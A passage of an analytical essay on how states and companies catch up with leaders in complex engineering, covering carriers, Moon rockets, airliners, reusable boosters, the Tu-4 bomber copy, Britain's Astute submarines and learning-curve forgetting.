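The United States publishes such figures for its newest carrier, and they are poor. USS *Gerald R. Ford*, delivered in 2017, introduced electromagnetic catapults, new arresting gear, new weapons elevators and a new radar all at once. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on their performance each year. The table combines the 2021 and 2022 figures in DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* with averages calculated from earlier test results in Defense Daily. The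 two sources may define a failure slightly differently.

| | Launches per catapult failure | Landings per arresting-gear failure |
|---|---|---|
| Early shipboard tests | 75 | 76 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 460 | 115 |
| March–June 2022 | 614 | 460 |
| Requirement | 4,166 | 16,500 |

The 2022 averages come from 1,841 launches and landings, so they are based on only about three catapult failures and four arresting-gear failures. With so few failures, the improvement in the catapults since 2021 could be due to chance, but the shortfall against the requirement is too large to be explained that way.

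The Navy wants the ship to sustain 160 flights a day. Over four days, that makes 640 launches and 640 landings. If failures occur at random at the 2022 rates, the chance of getting through without one is:

e^(−640/614) × e^(−640/460) ≈ 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9 percent

If both systems met their requirements, the chance would be 82 percent. A failure does not necessarily stop all flying, because the ship has four catapults. But they share energy storage, so the crew cannot easily shut one down for repair while the others keep working.

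Small faults have also disabled the ship. In August 2022 the *Ford* returned to port early because corroded fasteners had stopped the panels that deflect jet exhaust from working at all four catapults. In January 2025, more than seven years after delivery, a trial that simulated battle damage revealed previously undetected connections between the ship's systems.

Practice improved flight operations on the carrier *Ford* more than new parts did. Aircraft made 9,266 arrested landings on the ship in fiscal year 2023, almost as many as in the previous five years together. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found that the reliability of the catapults and arresting gear had not changed appreciably. But the crew had become more proficient and made some repairs faster, and the ship could support more flights.

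The catapults have improved gradually since then, according to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, but the crew still depends on technicians from outside the ship. The Navy has not supplied arresting-gear data in the form DOT&E needs to update its figure. The full test of how many flights the ship can sustain had not taken place by the time of the report, and DOT&E expects testing to continue into fiscal year 2027.

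The *Ford* has nevertheless fought and made the longest American carrier deployment since the Vietnam War. It had completed 36,863 electromagnetic launches by March 2026, according to MarineLink's *Trump Orders Carriers to Retrofit Aircraft Carriers, Return to Steam Catapults* (2026). Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, credited the class with a world-record flying rate in remarks published by Breaking Defense (2026). U.S. Fleet Forces Command said in February that preliminary data showed an increase, but that it was still analyzing the data. The ship can evidently launch many flights despite its unreliable equipment. There is no public information on how much this depends on extra technicians and spare parts.

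In August 2026 President Trump ordered the Navy to plan a return to steam catapults and hydraulic elevators on the fourth ship of the class. Trevithick (2026), in *Trump’s Demand For Steam Catapults On New Carriers Is A “Non-Starter”*, reported opposition from both parties in the Senate. Going back would require an expensive redesign, even though the Navy has used steam catapults for seventy years. The second ship is also late, partly because of its arresting gear and elevators, despite the lessons of the first.

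| Milestone | *Ford* | *Fujian* | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the ship | November 2013 | June 2022 | 8.6 |
| First sea trial | April 2017 | May 2024 | 7.1 |
| Commissioning | July 2017 | November 2025 | 8.3 |
| First aircraft catapulted | July 2017 | September 2025 (announced) | 8.2 |
| First long deployment | May 2023 | Not by early November 2026 | At least 3.5 |

The United States needed almost six years to get the *Ford* from commissioning to a long deployment. If the *Fujian* makes one in 2027, China will be about four years behind on that milestone, half the gap at commissioning. A follower can therefore narrow the gap while the leader struggles with a new design. But a first deployment does not show that a carrier can operate dependably, and the United States could rely on ten older carriers while it worked on the *Ford*.

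### Failure or choice?

Most states never tried to build large carriers, and many had good reasons. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to defend nearby seas and stop American carriers from approaching, and it could do both with submarines, bombers and long-range missiles. The difficulty of running carriers may also have influenced the choice, as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict.

The Soviet Union eventually wanted carriers, and in 1988 it began building a nuclear-powered one with catapults, the *Ulyanovsk*, but never finished it. The country's collapse is enough to explain why, so the project shows little about whether Soviet crews could have learned to use the ship.

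China chose missiles first and added carriers when it could afford both. According to *What China's carrier recruitment drive says about PLA Navy's long-term ambitions* (Dominguez, 2026), it remains committed to a carrier fleet that can operate far from home despite the growing threat from anti-ship missiles. The Lowy Institute's *A red banner year for the PLA* (2025) notes that photographs strongly suggest China is building a fourth carrier, this one nuclear-powered.

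China has developed its carriers fairly quickly. It went from the *Liaoning* to a carrier with electromagnetic catapults and stealth fighters in 13 years. The US Navy had 19 years between *Langley* and Pearl Harbor to learn with much simpler aircraft. China started with better technology and a foreign hull to practice on, but it had to train its own crews and has not yet tested them in combat.

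## Moon rockets, airliners and reusable boosters

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, so it entered the race to the Moon as the leader. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its flights, while NASA flew the Saturn V 13 times without losing one.

### Apollo and the N1

Soviet engineers had excellent components. The N1's engines burned kerosene and liquid oxygen more efficiently than any American engine, and in the 1990s an American company bought dozens of an improved version that had sat in storage for twenty years. But nobody could settle disputes between the leading designers, and the engineers could not test the whole first stage before it flew.

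*Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes how Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet spaceships, nearly came to blows with Valentin Glushko, the chief designer of rocket engines, over propellants. Glushko wanted toxic ones that stay liquid at room temperature. The two eventually stopped speaking, and Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau had mostly built aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's engines were so much smaller than the Saturn V's that the first stage of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, needed 30 of them, while the Saturn V's first stage needed five. A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, ran a separate program to fly cosmonauts around the Moon. Siddiqi argues that historians who pictured Soviet science as centrally controlled missed such conflicts.

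The American program was the more centralized of the two. An Apollo office at NASA headquarters had authority over the field centers and contractors. From 1964 its director was Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile program. Phillips required engineers to show how any design change would affect other parts before they made it. According to the NASA history *Command Modules and Program Changes*, the agency also asked the president of AT&T for systems engineers, and the company created a new division, Bellcomm, to supply them.

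This system had serious gaps. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. A year later, according to *Race with the Decade*, a senior NASA official visited nine subcontractors and found that the two main spacecraft builders knew too little about their suppliers' work to predict deliveries. But NASA could investigate such problems and demand changes, whereas Korolev could not give orders to Glushko.

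NASA also fired every Saturn V first stage on a test stand before launching it. The N1's first stage was 17 meters wide, too big for the railway, so workers welded its tanks together at the launch site. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet spaceflight, explains that the stage was also too big to fire fully assembled on the ground. To save weight, its engines had valves that could not reopen after closing, as New Space Economy notes, so an engine fired on a stand could not fly. The factory fired a sample from each batch and shipped the rest untested.

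| N1 launch | What went wrong | Would firing the full stage on the ground have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 1969 | The control system wrongly shut down two engines. Vibration broke a pipe and started a fire, and after about a minute the system shut down all the other engines | Probably |
| July 3, 1969 | An engine's pump exploded just after liftoff, apparently because of debris. The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad | Perhaps |
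| June 27, 1971 | The exhaust of the 30 engines made the rocket roll faster than its steering could correct | Probably not |
| November 23, 1972 | A planned shutdown of six engines sent a pressure surge through the pipes, and the stage exploded seconds before it would have finished its work | Probably |

The last column is a judgment, and the design bureaus disputed some of the causes at the time. Still, at least two of the four faults came from interactions between engines, pipes and controls that a full ground firing would also have produced. Instead, these faults appeared in flight, and each destroyed a complete rocket. The four launches were 15 months apart on average, so engineers learned of about one fault a year.

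A rocket with 30 engines can be reliable if it can fly on after losing a few. The N1 could, because its control system shut down the engine opposite a failed one to keep the thrust balanced. If each engine had a 98 percent chance of working, all 30 would work on only 55 percent of flights, but a rocket that could survive any two failures would survive 98 percent of them. This calculation assumes that one engine's failure doesn't cause others to fail. On the N1, fires, explosions and false signals spread from one engine to others. SpaceX's Super Heavy booster has flown successfully with 33 engines, but SpaceX can fire all of them together on the ground first.

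NASA took risks too. It flew the first Saturn V in November 1967 with all three stages live, a choice the NASA history *Apollo 4* calls an "eggs-in-one-basket decision" and a calculated risk. On the second flight, in April 1968, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third-stage engine would not restart. Scientists searched the flight data for the cause, as Time's *Space Setback for Saturn* described, and found that small fuel lines had vibrated until they broke. In ground tests, air had frozen onto the cold lines and damped the vibration, so the fault appeared only in a vacuum. Engineers reproduced it in a vacuum chamber and replaced the lines. The next Saturn V carried three people around the Moon that December.

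The Soviet Union also started late. The United States committed to a landing in May 1961, and the first Saturn I, a smaller forerunner of the Saturn V, flew that October. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* recounts that in June 1963 Korolev was still trying to get a commitment from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the Kremlin didn't approve the N1 for a landing until 1964, and designers then had to add six engines to the original 24 to lift the heavier load. Korolev died in January 1966.

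The late start is enough to explain why the Soviet Union lost the race, but it explains the N1's failures less well. A program three years behind Apollo should have had a working rocket by early 1971, but the N1 was still exploding in late 1972. A smaller budget is harder to rule out as a cause. Siddiqi cites a figure of 4.5 billion rubles for the project, about $5 billion at the official exchange rate, while Apollo cost about $25 billion. The official rate is a poor guide to what rubles could buy, but more money would have paid for a test stand. Rivalry made the shortage worse by splitting the money between two separate Moon programs.

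Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974 and stopped work on the N1. In 1987, after test-firing the core stage on the ground, his organization launched Energia, which could lift about 100 tons. The rocket worked on its first flight, although its payload then failed to reach orbit. This was nineteen and a half years after the first Saturn V launch, but for some of that time the Soviet Union was not trying to build a rocket of that class.

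### Two new airliners

A regulator has to certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly passengers in it. The manufacturer must prove with tests and documents that the aircraft meets every safety rule. Much of this work concerns how parts affect one another, such as whether a burst tire could cut both a hydraulic line and its backup, so certification is partly a test of systems integration.

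Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes the wings of the Boeing 787, failed to complete an airliner of its own. In 2008 the company launched a regional jet for about 90 passengers, later named the SpaceJet, and promised the first delivery for 2013. The aircraft first flew in November 2015. Mitsubishi postponed delivery six times, suspended most of the work in 2020 and cancelled the program in February 2023, after spending about 1 trillion yen.

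One of the postponements shows that the company did not know enough about how to arrange an airliner's systems. In January 2017 Mitsubishi announced a two-year delay because it had to move electronic equipment and reroute wiring. The individual devices worked, but engineers had laid them out so that a single event, such as a water leak or an explosion, could have disabled too many systems at once.

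A supplier can build excellent wings for decades without having to decide where everything goes in the aircraft or deal with the regulator, because Boeing does both. Japan had designed only one airliner since the Second World War, the YS-11, and had stopped making it in the 1970s. Few people with experience of certifying an airliner remained at the company or at the Japanese regulator.

Mitsubishi recruited hundreds of foreign specialists to gain the experience it needed. In 2018 the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier sued, alleging that some former employees had brought confidential certification documents with them. Mitsubishi later bought Bombardier's regional jet business, which ended the dispute but did not save the SpaceJet. The recruits came late, when the aircraft was already flying and changes to its layout were expensive.

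In 2023 Mitsubishi admitted that it had not understood at the outset how complex certification would be. It also gave commercial reasons for ending the SpaceJet program. Pilots' contracts at many American airlines limited the weight of the regional jets they could use, and the SpaceJet was too heavy. The pandemic then cut demand. A stronger market might have persuaded the company to continue, but these commercial problems do not explain why an aircraft due in 2013 still had no certificate ten years later.

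China's state-owned manufacturer COMAC has got further. Its first jet, the smaller ARJ21, took six years to go from first flight to Chinese certification, which gave the company and the regulator practice. The C919, a rival to the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737, first flew in 2017. It received Chinese certification in 2022, and COMAC delivered the first one to an airline that December, nearly seven years after Airbus delivered the first A320neo, the closest Western equivalent. The C919's engines come from CFM, a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran.

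By the end of September 2026 Chinese airlines had 43 C919s, about the number of A320-family aircraft that Airbus delivers in a month. They averaged 3.2 flights a day each, compared with 3.7 for the A320 in China (Global Times, *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*, 2026). That suggests fairly dependable operation, though schedules also depend on other factors, and airlines do not publish how often the aircraft needs unplanned repairs. The first C919s had their first deep maintenance checks in 2026, and the results should provide evidence of the aircraft's durability (Chen, *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*, 2026).

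European certification would be a harder test, because the European regulator has examined many airliners and is independent of COMAC's owner. In July 2026 its pilots were finishing their test flights. They had found no major hardware risks, according to sources quoted in Chen's *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026), but it was unclear when certification might follow. Politics could also affect the timing. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported that China was said to be holding up Airbus deliveries because Europe was slow to approve the C919. In August the C919 began its first international route, from Beijing to Mongolia.

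COMAC's deliveries fell by 35 percent in 2026. *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, by the aviation consultancy CAPA, attributed the fall mainly to trade tensions that restricted access to Western engines and electronics, along with programs that are still maturing. The United States had begun to limit the number of parts it licensed for export to the company, according to ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*. COMAC can integrate an airliner well enough to satisfy its home regulator, but it still depends on foreign companies for the parts that are hardest to make.

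COMAC could begin with one friendly regulator and state-owned airlines that were willing to wait, while Mitsubishi needed American customers, and therefore American approval, from the start. Because of this difference, their results alone don't show that COMAC is better at integration.

### Landing and reusing boosters

A rocket's first stage, or booster, lifts it through most of the atmosphere and traditionally falls into the sea. To land instead, the booster has to keep some fuel in reserve. After separating, it turns around, restarts some engines to slow down, steers with small fins and fires its engines again just before touchdown. Mathematicians and engineers had published ways to calculate such a landing before anyone landed the booster of an orbital rocket.

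SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. Its rivals took about ten years longer to land a booster from an orbital launch.

| Booster | First attempt to land or catch it | First success | Attempts needed | First reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | January 2015 | December 2015 | 3 | March 2017 |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | January 2025 | November 2025 | 2 | April 2026 |
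| Long March 10B (Chinese state) | July 2026 | July 2026 | 1 | Not by December 6, 2026 |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace, China) | December 2025 | August 2026 | 2 | Not by December 6, 2026 |

Once these followers had a suitable rocket to practice with, they learned to land it in less than a year, as SpaceX had. They spent most of the ten years deciding to attempt a landing and building the rocket.

Many rivals had an economic reason to hesitate to adopt reusable boosters. Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026) puts the first stage at about 70 percent of a rocket's cost and propellants at 1 to 3 percent. Reusing the first stage could save much of that cost, but the fuel and landing gear needed to recover it reduce the payload. Suppose a launch without reuse costs $100 million, including $70 million for the booster, and the rocket can carry 20 tons, or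 12 if the booster returns. These payloads are close to the planned figures for another Chinese rocket, the Long March 12B.

cost per launch = other costs + booster cost ÷ number of flights + average refurbishment

Without reuse, a launch costs $5 million per ton. If a booster flies ten times and each refurbishment costs $7 million, the average launch costs $43.3 million, or $3.6 million per ton. If each refurbishment costs $35 million, reuse raises the cost to $5.7 million per ton. In 2015 nobody outside SpaceX could know which refurbishment cost was closer to the truth, and a company with few launches a year had little reason to find out. Europe had committed to the Ariane 6, which discards its boosters, a year before the first Falcon 9 landing.

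Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX was founded, and gave it billions of dollars. In November 2015 it landed a small rocket that had briefly reached space, a month before SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster. But Blue Origin's first orbital rocket, New Glenn, did not fly until January 2025. SpaceX had been launching satellites for paying customers since 2013, and could experiment with landing the boosters after they had done their job on those launches. Blue Origin lagged mostly because it took so long to build a very large rocket and its engines, which was more a problem of integration and management than of knowing how to land.

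Blue Origin's success did not last long either. It reused its first recovered booster in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *In a surprise launch, China debuts another big rocket designed for reusability*. On May 28, a New Glenn exploded during a test on the rocket's only launch pad. EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) reported that the company's new target for resuming flights was January 2027.

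It is harder to say when China began serious work on landing boosters. State engineers had tested steering fins on rockets since at least 2019, according to *Long March 12A reached orbit on its first relaunch attempt* (2025). If the work began with those tests, at least three of the ten and a half years between the Falcon 9 and Long March 10B landings had already passed. SpaceX took about half of the remaining seven years to get from its first low-altitude landing tests in 2012 to the Falcon 9 landing. But Chinese engineers were also developing new rockets and engines during those seven years, while SpaceX was adapting a rocket it already had.

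China's first two attempts to recover a booster, with Zhuque-3 and the Long March 12A, both failed in December 2025. SatNews (2025) then described China as about a decade behind the United States. That was accurate in calendar time, but China succeeded only seven months later, on July 10, 2026, when a Long March 10B booster descended into a net on a platform at sea. Scientific American noted that nobody else had recovered a booster on a rocket's first launch. State engineers had rehearsed in February, when a related rocket came down 200 meters from the recovery ship and the crew simulated a capture.

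LandSpace used what it learned from its crash to change the second Zhuque-3. It lit fewer engines for the landing, made the booster more resistant to heat and stress, and added a system that predicts where the booster will come down. The booster landed upright on August 19. It later toppled over because a fire had apparently weakened a leg, according to Space Daily's *China’s LandSpace stuck the landing on 19 August* (2026).

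Reusing boosters routinely also requires knowing how much to inspect after a flight. LandSpace took the nine recovered engines apart and tested them, and in November all nine passed. An engineer quoted in *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests* (Chu, 2026) said that the hardest decision was how much to inspect, and that knowing which parts to open and which to leave alone "only comes from real flight data." SpaceX had far more of these data. *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn* (Wicho, 2025) reported that SpaceX had landed 532 boosters by November 2025, and *China successfully lands its Zhuque-3 rocket, rivaling Blue Origin and SpaceX* (Scientific American, 2026) reported that one of its boosters had flown 36 times by July 2026.

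Neither Chinese booster had flown again by December 6, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026). SpaceX was flying most of its missions on used boosters by 2020, so China is already about six years behind in routine reuse, and the gap is still growing. A follower could shorten it by launching often, since every flight provides data. Both Chinese developers have a reason to launch often because they have large satellite networks to put into orbit.

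### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The best evidence that a determined state can copy a complex machine comes from the Second World War. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it kept the aircraft. The B-29 was among the most complex machines of its time, with pressurized cabins and remote-controlled gun turrets. Developing and building the fleet cost the United States more than the atomic bomb did.

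In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and measured and weighed every piece, used another for flight tests and training, and kept the third whole for reference. About 900 factories and institutes took part. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than three years after the first B-29 landed in Soviet territory. Soviet factories built about 850.

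Exact copying was still difficult. The B-29's skin was one-sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimeters) thick in places, but Soviet mills rolled aluminum in metric sizes. Always rounding up to the next metric size would have made the aircraft too heavy, and always rounding down would have made it too weak, so engineers recalculated the loads and mixed thicknesses. The Tu-4 was only about 1 percent heavier than the original.

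Having an intact aircraft helped Tupolev's engineers most, because they could check nearly every choice against it and so avoid most of the copying errors that do so much damage in Rivkin's model. They could copy the position of a pipe without knowing why an American engineer had put it there. Stalin's order also discouraged them from making improvements that might have upset something else. China's designers had stolen files and the wreck of a different aircraft, but no intact F-22 to measure and fly.

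Soviet industry could also make most of what the engineers measured. It had built the American DC-3 transport under license since before the war, so its factories knew American methods and had already converted one aircraft from inches to metric units. The Tu-4 used Soviet guns and a Soviet engine, which was already in development and came from a family that began with a licensed American engine. Tupolev's organization had designed large bombers for twenty years and was working on its own four-engined bomber when the order came. It had the absorptive capacity that Gilli and Gilli found missing in later imitators.

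Stalin's political authority also helped, because he could make hundreds of factories treat the bomber as urgent, and few managers would have dared to deliver a part late. The N1 also had the Kremlin's approval, but it failed. Korolev had no Saturn V to take apart, and Soviet leaders never forced Glushko to work with him.

The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29 first saw combat. By then the B-29's jet-powered replacement, the B-47, had been flying for more than a year. Over Korea in 1951, Soviet-built jet fighters shot down so many B-29s that the US Air Force stopped using the bombers in daylight.

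## What happens when the capability lapses or is handed over

A rival state differs from the leader in many ways, including its budget, industry, aims and access to secrets, so the effect of experience is easier to see when a country loses an experienced organization and then tries to repeat its own work. The country still has its old drawings and most of its facilities, so secrecy cannot explain a decline. Secrecy also matters much less when a leader willingly teaches someone else.

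### The *Astute* submarines

After *Dreadnought*, its first nuclear submarine, Britain designed five more classes and built 26 boats, all but three of them at a yard in Barrow, in northwest England. The Ministry of Defence had hundreds of engineers and designers working on the early stages of each design, and about 50 people at the yard to check the work. At its height the yard employed more than 13,000 people.

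When the Cold War ended, the government dropped its plans for an ambitious new attack submarine and began planning a cheaper one, which became the *Astute* class. Designers had largely finished the previous class, the *Vanguard* missile submarines, in the late 1980s, but the ministry did not sign a contract for *Astute* until March 1997. Employment at Barrow fell to about 3,000, and the remaining designers also had to work on surface ships. Meanwhile the government was moving responsibilities to private companies to save money. The ministry closed the offices that had overseen and accepted earlier submarines, and cut its staff at the yard to four.

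RAND, an American research organization, interviewed managers from the ministry and the yard for *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study of what followed. The winning bidder, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine. It bid less than the Barrow yard's owner, whose higher price proved more realistic. GEC Marconi bought the yard during the competition but had to keep the two bidding teams apart, so the yard's staff saw the details of the winning bid too late. They then realized that the other team had not understood how hard the job was.

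The contract price was £2.4 billion, less than the ministry's estimate, and the reserve for unexpected problems had shrunk from £451 million to £133 million during the negotiations. The ministry assumed that only 4 of the 13 major systems would need a new design, but 10 were new or extensively modified. Many parts from earlier classes were no longer available because their makers had left the business.

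The design team worked near London, far from the yard's remaining submarine designers. The contract tied payments to how much pipe and cable the yard installed, so the yard put them in before the design was complete and later had to rip some out.

Barrow's workers were used to drawings with little detail and relied on their experience to decide how to build from them. A full set of *Vanguard* drawings would therefore have left out much of what a newcomer needed. The new computer-generated drawings for *Astute* specified the steps, but this conflicted with the workers' habits and caused further delays.

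There was no effective system for tracking progress, and the ministry had too few people at the yard to notice the problems. Their scale became clear only in August 2002, when *Astute* was more than three years late and hundreds of millions of pounds over budget.

In 2003 the ministry turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American builder of nuclear submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on *Astute*, a dozen or so in Barrow and the rest in Connecticut over a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, produce detailed drawings and write a master plan for the project. They also taught the yard's workers to fit out hull sections while the sections stood on end. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director at the yard.

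Testing caused more trouble because the yard had not tested a new submarine for about ten years. In September 2007, three months after the launch, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal. In 2009, Britain's National Audit Office put the delay at 57 months and the contract's cost overrun at £1.35 billion, or 53 percent. *Astute* joined the navy in August 2010.

### Other explanations for the overrun

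The loss of experience was one of several changes since the *Vanguard* class. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. The ministry added a sixth torpedo tube and a chamber for divers after signing the contract, and nuclear safety rules became stricter. The ministry had also expected new three-dimensional design software to save labor, but adapting it to submarines increased costs instead. The price was too low from the start, so even an experienced team might have struggled with these changes.

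American programs provide a useful comparison. RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) reports how far four submarine designs exceeded their original plans:

| Class | Growth in design cost | Growth in design schedule |
|---|---|---|
| *Ohio* (US) | 42% | 45% |
| *Seawolf* (US) | 212% | 107% |
| *Virginia* (US) | 12% | 12% |
| *Astute* (Britain) | 112% | 84% |

The *Seawolf* had the worst overrun, although American submarine designers had worked without a break. It was an ambitious boat, and the Navy had split the design between two competing companies, one responsible for the front and the other for the back. For the *Virginia*, a single company led the design, and its designers worked with builders and Navy staff from early on. Keeping experienced people employed is evidently not enough if they are badly organized. Four programs are too few to separate the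 effects of organization, ambition and experience, but because the *Seawolf* overran without a gap, it is hard to blame most of *Astute*'s overrun on the gap alone.

Electric Boat's contribution is also hard to isolate because, around the time it arrived, the ministry renegotiated the contract, added about £430 million and began to rebuild its own staff at the yard. Still, Britain needed people from another country to help it finish this submarine, even though it had the records of all its earlier ones.

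### The price of letting skills erode

By 2005 the US Navy was approaching its own gap. For the first time since the 1950s it would have no new nuclear submarine to design, perhaps for years. It asked RAND whether the two companies that designed its submarines, Electric Boat and Northrop Grumman Newport News, should keep designers they did not currently need. RAND built a simulation that worked through the coming decades in four steps:

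1. Estimate how much design work each company would have in each quarter.
2. Hire or lay off staff to match it, within limits on how fast a company can grow.
3. Calculate how much work the staff would complete, given their experience and the time they spent training newcomers.
4. Add up the cost of wages, hiring, training, layoffs and delay.

The main scenario assumed that the next submarine would take 35 million hours of work over 15 years, starting in 2014.

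| If one company did the whole design | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay if skills eroded first | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cost after letting skills erode | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them and then designing the submarine | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |

Newport News would do worse partly because its work on a new aircraft carrier was due to end around 2015, which would leave it with fewer people to rebuild from.

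These projections are based on figures from the two companies, which stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep staff. RAND assumed that each 1 percent of delay adds 1 percent to the cost. It also assumed that engineers who support existing submarines could not help train new designers, which probably made the gap look worse. On the other hand, it assumed that a company can always rebuild, however small it has become, and left out the cost of construction mistakes caused by late drawings. Electric Boat had identified 639 technical skills that submarine design requires, and about a tenth of technical skills take ten years on the job to develop.

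The study's summary, *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), recommended that the Navy seriously consider starting the next design by 2009 and spreading it over 20 years. This would keep designers doing real work and could cost less than paying them to wait, though parts of the design might be obsolete before the first boat was launched.

Even on the companies' own figures, the loss would not be permanent, because a shrunken workforce would still finish the submarine, three to seven years late. In an earlier RAND study of 11 aircraft programs, manufacturers also recovered, taking about 10 to 40 months after a restart to deliver their first aircraft. That aircraft required more labor than the last one before the break, but less than the first one ever built. The manufacturers had lost some of what they had learned, while tools, drawings and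 returning workers had presumably preserved the rest.

### How fast do organizations forget?

Economists study such losses with learning curves. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell steadily as a factory built more of them. His results gave rise to a rule of thumb that each doubling of total output cuts the work per aircraft by 20 percent. Forgetting adds a second equation:

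hours for the next unit = A × E^(−b)

experience next month = (1 − d) × E + units built this month

E is the stock of experience, measured in units built, and A is the hours needed when E is 1. The exponent b sets how fast workers learn, and is about 0.32 for a 20 percent learning curve. The depreciation rate d is the share of experience lost each month.

Suppose that a shipyard has the experience of 100 ships and that A is a million hours. The next ship will take about 227,000 hours. If the yard closes for a year first, the answer depends heavily on d:

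| Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year | Hours for the next ship | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ships | 227,000 | None |
| 3% | 69 ships | 255,000 | 12% |
| 6% | 48 ships | 288,000 | 27% |
| 15% | 14 ships | 425,000 | 87% |
| 25% | 3 ships | 690,000 | 204% |

The rates come from research on Liberty ships, the standardized cargo ships that American yards built by the thousand in the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' knowledge decayed rapidly. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo, who put the 1990 estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month and a later one by the economist Peter Thompson at 3 to 6 percent. At Thompson's rates, a closed yard would lose half its knowledge in one to two years. In his 2007 reanalysis, Thompson used records from the National Archives, allowed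 for changes in the mix of ships, and concluded that the true rate might even be zero.

Some of the original learning is also in doubt, because output per worker can rise for other reasons. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards. He found that its large gains in output per worker were strongly associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures.

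*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard 2000) uses labor records for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, although a learning curve without forgetting predicts that they would keep falling.

Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, so the company repeatedly laid off workers and had to train others when orders recovered. Union rules made this more disruptive because current employees usually had the right to move into an open job. Each move left another vacancy, so a single opening could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs. Much of the workforce could therefore be new to its tasks even after years at Lockheed.

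Benkard considered several other explanations for the increase in labor hours per aircraft. A strike in late 1977 had little effect on production, which was already very slow, and hours reached a second peak more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers during the slump, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but this peak came when output was high again. However, Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage in 1978. Benkard found evidence that experience decayed and that it carried over only partly to new versions, so some of the increase reflects work that was new to everyone.

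Design work may be different. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* analyzed seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found almost no loss of knowledge. But the firm was active, so its records offer little evidence about what happens when a design team has no projects for years.

Rapid forgetting would make a lead easier to lose and easier to catch up with. Under the second equation, a yard that builds one ship a month can never have more than 1/d ships' worth of experience. At a 25 percent monthly loss the limit is four ships, and a newcomer building at the same rate would reach 90 percent of that in eight months. At 3 percent the limit is 33 ships, and the newcomer would need more than six years to reach 90 percent. An old leader benefits most from its past when knowledge decays slowly, or when it keeps producing much faster than its rivals.

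### Britain's American reactor

Britain got its first nuclear submarine to sea sooner by buying an American power plant. It was already developing its own submarine reactor when a 1958 agreement with the United States allowed it to buy one complete S5W plant, the type used in the American *Skipjack* class. Westinghouse supplied the plant to Rolls-Royce and Associates, a company formed with staff from several British engineering firms. *Dreadnought*, which used the American plant, entered service in 1963, and *Valiant*, the first all-British nuclear submarine, followed in 1966. France did not buy a complete American plant, and its first nuclear submarine entered service in 1971.

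Britain received technical information along with the plant, and the two companies' engineers dealt with each other directly. British engineers could measure a proven plant and question its makers, and the navy could learn to run one at sea before relying on a British design, which drawings alone would not have allowed. But the transfer worked quickly partly because Britain had built almost 500 submarines by the end of the Second World War and had its own nuclear industry. It also began building *Valiant* in 1962, before *Dreadnought* entered service, so it cannot have learned everything it needed from operating the American plant.

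### AUKUS

AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, involves a much larger transfer to a country with less experience. Australia has no nuclear power stations and completed its most recent submarine, a diesel-electric one, in 2003.

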